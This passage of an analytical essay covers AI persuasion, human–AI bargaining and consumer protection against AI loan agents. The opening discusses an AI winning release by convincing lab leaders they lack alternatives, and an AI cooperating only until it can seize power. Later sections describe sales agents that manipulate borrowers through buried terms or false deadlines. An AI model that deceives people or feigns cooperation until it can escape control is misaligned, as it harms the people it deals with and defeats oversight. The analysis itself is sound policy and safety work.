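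They give two main reasons. First, humans sometimes keep promises against their own interests because they evolved a dislike of cheating, and training is unlikely to produce the same instinct in an AI. Second, nobody could punish a superintelligent AI for breaking its word. A weaker AI might make the promise sincerely, but it couldn't bind the smarter AI it would become, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four.

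Even an AI that could bind itself to a deal would have trouble proving it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer should pay only if they are at least 80% sure that it works. Sellers who can tell that a buyer knows nothing about cars will offer the broken ones. Humans are in that buyer's position because they can't inspect an AI's mind well enough to know how it would behave as a superintelligence.

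How sure people need to be that an AI will keep its promise depends on what happens if they refuse the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a laboratory bargaining with its AI while a reckless developer is two months away from building another AI that would kill everyone. If the laboratory's leaders think humanity has a 10% chance of surviving without the deal, they might accept it even if they see only a 20% chance that the AI will keep its promise. But if they could warn the government and get the other developer stopped, the chance of surviving without the deal might be 60%, and accepting would be a disastrous mistake. So an AI could win its release without seeming trustworthy, as long as it persuaded the leaders that they had no other option.

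Assadi thinks AIs might leave human property alone even if they have no sense of honour. If there are many AIs and some seize what humans own, each of the others has to worry that it will be next. Assadi admits this argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, or if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI ability driven by software alone at 5% to 10%, but he made that estimate before the recent evidence of faster progress that changed Linch's forecasts.

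Both sides cite the treaties that Native Americans made with European settlers and the United States. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that settlers broke some of these agreements once the tribes could no longer resist. Assadi replies that expelling the Cherokees hurt the Americans, because other tribes stopped taking American offers seriously. But this loss of trust didn't save the Cherokees' land.

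Trade might keep the peace between people and an AI at first but fail as the AI grows stronger. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year by trading with people, and could instead seize 10 units at once and end the trade for good. It does at least as well by trading if it values each year's gain at 90% or more of the previous year's, because continued trade is then worth at least 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If it becomes able to seize 1,000 units, trading does as well only if it values each year's gain at 99.9% or more of the previous year's. Salib and Goldstein's case for repeated trade is therefore strongest while neither side could win outright, and people might be wrong to treat years of good behaviour as proof that the AI will still cooperate once it could win.

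### What refusing would cost

Refusing every large deal would also be dangerous, because some deals are available only while people don't know who will win. Forethought compares this to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck their house.

Its main example concerns the US and China. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is as valuable as going from 100 to 1,000. On this assumption, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed

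√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

Persuasion can do as much harm by preventing an agreement as by securing one. If the two countries agreed to share, they could have 5,000 units each. Either should accept an equal split unless its chance of winning is above about 92%. An AI adviser that convinced a president the chance was 95%, when it was really 50%, would talk the country out of a very good deal.

The benefit depends on Forethought's assumption, because a leader who valued every unit equally would see almost no difference between the gamble and the split. The countries would also have to enforce the agreement without a higher authority. Forethought suggests they could jointly build an AI-controlled force to do this, but is unsure whether it would work.

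People with different moral views could gain from trade too. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides think the world is better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary society, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible across the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy they could reach, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. But bargaining could also produce threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care handed over their resources. And if only a few people still have power when the bargaining starts, most moral views may have nobody to represent them.

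Agreements with an end date could keep some of the benefits without binding people forever. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought suggests a similar deal that covers only resources people are likely to use within about 20 years. But both sides might spend those 20 years racing to be the stronger party when they renegotiate. If one side is an AI whose abilities are growing quickly, humans would probably get worse terms the second time.

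## Choosing protections for people who are offered a deal

An end date gives the parties to a treaty a second chance to decide, and consumer law gives borrowers a similar chance by letting them cancel some contracts. Other rules apply earlier, while a seller is preparing its pitch or talking to a customer. Rules against lying are the easiest to write, so a good test of any protection is whether it works against an AI seller that tells no lies, such as the loan agent that sends a borrower 200 true statements in 15 minutes and puts the payment schedule after the first 140.

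### Banning manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which can be financial. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

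Under the European Commission's guidelines from the same month, the ban covers systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. A lender that rewarded its AI agent for getting signatures therefore couldn't escape the ban just by showing that it never told the agent to manipulate anyone. The guidelines' examples of illegal exploitation include an AI system that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. The ban doesn't cover ordinary lawful advertising.

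A regulator would have a good case against an agent that invents a ten-minute deadline to rush people who are short of money. A case based on the 200 true statements would be harder to make. The regulator would have to show that using so many was a manipulative technique and not just thoroughness, that this borrower would otherwise have refused, and that losing £7,907 is significant harm. The best evidence would be company records showing that the lender had tried several versions of the pitch and kept the one that left borrowers most confused.

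The experiments also give some reason to doubt that banning certain persuasion techniques would prevent many bad deals. In the investment test by Akbulut and colleagues, an AI told not to deceive people persuaded about as many of them to invest as an AI told to manipulate them.

A ban on all AI persuasion would avoid these problems of proof but cover far too much. *Artificial Influence* notes that the Thai government supports Thai restaurants abroad partly to improve foreigners' opinion of Thailand. By that standard, almost anything an AI system produces could be a means of persuasion. *Artificial Influence* adds that few countries can block foreign systems, and that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can copy them without limit.

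### Labels

The AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This prevents some frauds, since an AI that is honestly labelled can't pose as a fellow borrower whose life improved because of the loan. Labels do much less to protect a borrower from an agent that is openly an AI. Labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't generally made them less persuasive, and the main exception, the trial of AI callers offering loan renewals, dates from 2019.

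A label would be more useful if it revealed what the seller wants. "This assistant earns a commission if you sign" gives the borrower a reason to look elsewhere, whereas "This is an AI" doesn't. But in the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels roughly doubled people's accuracy at spotting promoted books, while the drop in how often people chose those books was small enough to be due to chance. People may notice that an assistant is biased but have no other information to base their choice on.

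### Slower sellers and accurate claims

Limiting an AI's speed and message length would remove the advantage that seems to matter most in conversations about policy. But a borrower protected by such a rule would still face a seller as persuasive as a coached champion debater, since AI did that well when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to a human pace. The slower replies didn't put people off either, since conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges with the limited AI and 6.5 at full speed.

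A lender could also avoid the limit by spreading the 200 statements over a week. The limit might not prevent many signatures anyway, because in the petition experiments, supplying facts was the least effective way to get people to act.

Duties of accuracy govern what the agent tells people rather than how much it tells them. *Artificial Influence* distinguishes narrow truthfulness from broad truthfulness. An AI is narrowly truthful if it avoids statements it could have recognised as probably false. Broad truthfulness also rules out using true statements to mislead, and requires the AI to be informative and to express the right degree of confidence. The narrow duty is easier to enforce, but the truthful loan agent already meets it. The broad duty would prohibit that agent's conduct, but someone would have to judge which true statements were misleading.

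*Artificial Influence* describes two ways to enforce honesty. Inspectors could certify how a company built its AI, or people and other AI systems could check the AI's statements afterwards. Under either method, pressure to be honest might lead developers to produce a model that believes its own falsehoods, or one whose lies are harder to detect.

Another gap in consumer protection is exaggerated praise. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't evaluate "puffery", such as a claim that something is the best product ever, presumably because customers discount such claims from advertisers. They may not discount them from an assistant they have trusted for a year.

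A simpler duty would require the agent to state the yearly payment of £1,500, the total of £22,500 and the equivalent interest rate of 12.4% before making any other claim. The agent would then have to ask the borrower how much they will pay and for how long, and it couldn't accept a signature until they answered correctly. This would stop an agent from hiding the payment schedule. But a determined seller could coach people to give the right answers, and a borrower who knows the total can still care too little about the later payments.

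### An adviser on the borrower's side

An AI adviser could compare the loan with others before the borrower signs. If it found the bank loan at 8%, the borrower would pay £1,168 a year instead of £1,500 and save about £4,980 over 15 years.

An adviser of this kind could protect people from the truthful seller when a fact-checker couldn't. *Artificial Influence* suggests an AI that warns people about deceptive language, but it would find nothing false to flag in 200 true statements. The adviser has to notice what the seller left out, such as a rival lender's rate. It could also pick out the four or five statements that matter to the decision.

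People with stronger agents get better terms when they haggle, but the agent's strength matters less when the contract is fixed. A borrower's free adviser can calculate the present value of 15 payments as well as the lender's best model can. The lender's agent would still have an advantage in arguing about the borrower's needs, for example by persuading the borrower that a bank would turn them down.

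The evidence that advisers would protect people is indirect. A later correction reversed AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories, which suggests a second opinion can undo a persuasive conversation. But agents in simulated bargaining misled their own users in 14.3% of games, and an adviser that earns referral fees has a reason to leave out the cheapest lender. A regulator could require advisers to take no money from lenders. It could also test them with invented borrowers whose best option is known.

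The borrower also has to ask for advice. Someone who already trusts the lender's agent may see no need for it, and may not know enough to be suspicious. Knowing more about a subject seems to help only a little. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. An adviser would protect more people if the lender had to send it the terms automatically and wait for its reply.

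### Cancelling the deal, or waiting for the cash

In the UK, people can withdraw from most consumer credit agreements within 14 days. They then have 30 days to return the money with interest. The right is simple to use because borrowers don't have to prove that anyone misled them, so it applies whether or not the seller told the truth.

Few people seem to use their right to cancel during a cooling-off period. When the American law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses covered by cooling-off rules, most reported that few or no customers cancelled. Some customers who didn't cancel were no doubt happy with their purchases, but present bias could also keep people from cancelling a loan.

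The borrower who halves all later amounts signs because the 15 payments feel like a cost of only £8,953. A week later, cancelling would mean repaying £10,000 now to escape payments that still feel like £8,953. That feels like a loss of £1,047, so the borrower keeps the loan. A longer cancellation period wouldn't help, because cancelling would feel like the same loss every day.

The right to cancel works better for someone whose impatience was temporary. For example, a borrower might normally give later amounts a weight of 0.6, but only 0.5 during the agent's pitch. A week later, with the weight back at 0.6, the payments feel like £10,744, so returning the £10,000 to escape them looks worthwhile, provided the borrower hasn't spent it.

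Delaying the cash protects both borrowers. If the £10,000 arrives a year after signing, the borrower who halves later amounts values it at

0.5 × £10,000 ÷ 1.03 ≈ £4,854.

The payments still feel like £8,953, so the borrower refuses. The rule makes the borrower apply the same impatience to the cash as to the payments, without changing how impatient they are.

The delay may not need to last a whole year. In this model, people give everything after the present half as much weight, so a two-week delay would work nearly as well if "the present" lasts less than two weeks. But the borrower must not be able to make the final decision on the day the money arrives.

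| When the cash arrives | What the cash feels like | What the payments feel like | Borrower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | £10,000 | £8,953 | Signs |
| At signing, with a right to cancel | £10,000 to give back | £8,953 to escape | Keeps the loan |
| A year after signing | £4,854 | £8,953 | Refuses |
| 14 days after signing, with no further decision | £4,994 | £8,953 | Refuses |
| 14 days after signing, but only if the borrower confirms that day | £10,000 | £8,964 | Confirms |

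The rule in the last row is easy to get wrong. If people have to confirm a loan after two weeks but get the money as soon as they confirm, they face the original temptation again, so the wait may not protect them. The money should arrive some time after they confirm.

Delay hurts people the loan would help. Someone with £10,000 of card debt at 25% gains £4,211 from the deal if the cash arrives at signing, but only £2,211 if it arrives a year later and the payment dates stay the same. A one-year delay therefore costs this debtor £2,000, but it saves a borrower with savings at 3% from losing £7,907. It does more good than harm unless there are more than about four such debtors for every saver who would otherwise sign. With a 14-day delay, the debtor loses only about £96 in card interest. Either delay would be too long for a tenant who faces eviction on Friday. The rule could let the lender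 pay a landlord or card company directly and immediately, which would cover urgent bills without giving the borrower spare cash.

Other firms might undo the delay. If a firm offered £9,000 today for the right to collect the £10,000 next year, the borrower would again get cash now that feels worth more than £8,953. The law would have to stop borrowers from selling the payment in advance.

A right to repay early would also help. UK law gives it to most consumer borrowers, though lenders can sometimes charge a small fee. After the first yearly payment, the borrower would still owe about £9,740. Someone with savings could pay that off and, without a fee, cut their total loss from £7,907 to about £913. The borrower who halves later amounts wouldn't do this, because the 14 remaining payments feel like only £8,472, which is less than repaying now would take. But they might replace the loan with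 a bank loan at 8%, which would lower their payments to about £1,181 a year and require no cash today. A lender could try to avoid these rights by calling the deal a purchase of future income instead of a loan, so regulators would have to classify deals by how the money moves.

### Asking a court to undo the deal

A borrower who misses every deadline can still ask a court to set the contract aside. The oldest ground is misrepresentation, which in English law requires a false statement of fact that helped persuade the person to sign. A half-truth can count, as in *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), where a seller of land described farms as let to tenants without mentioning that the tenants had given notice to leave. So the borrower might have a case if the agent truthfully wrote that the contract contained no interest rate and left them thinking the loan was cheap. But a claim against the agent with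 200 true statements would probably fail, because that agent included the payment schedule and English law generally doesn't require a seller to point out that a bank is cheaper.

The doctrine of undue influence fits an AI companion much better than a stranger. English courts can presume undue influence when one person placed trust and confidence in another and then agreed to something that calls for an explanation. The stronger party then has to show that the weaker one acted freely, and independent advice is good evidence of that. A borrower who had confided in the agent every day for a year, then borrowed at 12.4% despite having savings in the bank, could plausibly argue undue influence, but one who had met the agent 15 minutes earlier would have little chance of success. It is less clear how a court would treat trust in software, especially if one company ran the companion and another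 made the loan.

Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract. American courts usually look for problems with both the terms and how the parties agreed to them. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a federal appeals court considered whether important terms had been "hidden in a maze of fine print". Putting the payment schedule after 140 other statements seems to hide it in a similar way. But the terms would also have to be very harsh, and a 12.4% rate is well below what many credit cards charge. The deal is bad for this borrower because they had better alternatives, so a judge who compared it only with the market might see nothing wrong.

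Consumer protection law poses a greater risk to the truthful seller. Under EU rules on unfair commercial practices, a trader can break the law by giving important information unclearly or at the wrong time, and the UK has similar rules. A regulator wouldn't have to find a false statement. It could also act for thousands of borrowers at once, whereas an individual might have to spend more on a lawyer than the £7,907 they lost.

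### Enforcement by consumer agencies

Consumer agencies have already acted against websites that push people into decisions. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. That November, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened investigations into eight companies over their online sales practices. The issues included whether time-limited offers ended when the companies said they would. An AI agent that set a false ten-minute deadline would raise the same issue.

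These cases concerned web pages, which every customer sees in roughly the same form and an investigator can save. An AI agent can write a different pitch for each customer, so an agency would need the company's transcripts or many test customers. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from people's engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

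### How AI developers treat persuasion

Consumer agencies mostly act after people have been harmed. Developers could act earlier by testing how persuasive a model is before they release it or by training it not to manipulate people.

OpenAI used to test for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its process for handling severe risks, but removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't qualify and that it would address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

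The decision fits those conditions for small deals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each bad loan cost the borrower $10,000, it would take 20 million such loans to do $200 billion of harm, and courts or regulators could still reverse some of it. The decision is harder to defend for deals that give an AI control of an army or a government, because the harm could be both severe and irreversible. Persuasion is also measurable, as the experiments with thousands of participants show.

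Critics objected at the time. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and reported that the company's own model o3, when asked to evaluate it, recommended putting persuasion back. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, objected instead that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning, which is extra training for a particular purpose, is one way to make a model more persuasive.

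OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, but it did so because of security risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite began after the company's model Astra came close to a critical level of hacking ability. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most advanced models must assess. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. That would include a campaign for a constitutional amendment or an AI's attempt to persuade a president, but probably not an attempt to talk one person into a bad loan.

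OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, partly to meet the code. The framework therefore lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It sets out levels of danger for the other three but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring how people use a model after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

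Monitoring suits covert political campaigns, because hundreds of fake accounts leave a pattern that no test of the model would reveal. It is less suitable for a 15-year loan, since borrowers may not complain for years. It also can't cover a seller that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Testing a model before release would at least show how large the danger is before millions of people can talk to it.

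Google DeepMind has gone further towards testing, adding harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "critical capability level", a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company defines this level as manipulative ability that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company's tests use human participants to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds (Google DeepMind, 2026). In March 2026, the company still described the level as exploratory.

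Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers manipulation in its section on misuse. That category fits a fraudster who uses a model to deceive people, but it fits less well when an AI manipulates people for its own aims, or when an AI sales agent has learned to manipulate them because its training rewarded getting signatures.

Anthropic's clearest rules on manipulation concern how its model Claude should behave. In 2024, the company acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them in its safety policy, because it thought the capability was too poorly understood. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on regular risk reports and provides for outside reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect in July.

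Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in January 2026, which says Claude shouldn't exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reason. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it talks about but can't have it manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency. According to the constitution, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

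Under these rules, a lender could tell Claude to discuss only the lender's own loan, but could not tell it to invent a deadline. The warning sign also helps against a truthful seller, since an agent could hardly tell the borrower, "I left the payment schedule until late so that you would be too tired to study it." But a written rule works only as well as the training behind it. It also permits honest influence, which can be strong. In Anthropic's experiment with data analysts, an agent instructed to make an honest case got them to choose its preferred method 86% of the time.

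### Rules that would block good advice

Someone who would gain £4,211 by replacing their card debt needs an AI that will argue for the switch. Strict rules against persuasion could limit it to listing a few options and leave the person paying 25% interest. Such rules could also stop an assistant from talking someone out of sending their savings to a fraudster.

OpenAI's earlier rules on politics show how this can happen. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, barred them from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a 41-year-old father wanted the model to challenge his choice of candidate. It could give him general arguments for the other side but couldn't tailor its persuasion to him, even though he had asked. OpenAI reasoned that anyone could otherwise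 get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The father got less useful help so that the model wouldn't help someone else manipulate him.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which includes guidance that applies well beyond politics. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to information they lack, consequences they overlooked or more time to think. For instance, a model can mention that a user might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made, because that would risk "paternalism or worse".

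This is close to Tarsney's standard of what a person would endorse with full information and enough time, except that the person keeps the final say. An assistant following this approach would show the saver that the loan costs them £7,907 and suggest waiting a week. If they still wanted the money, it would help them apply. This respects the saver's choice, but it gives little protection to someone who understands the figures and still gives everything that comes later half the weight. A rule about when the cash arrives would protect that person more than any advice.
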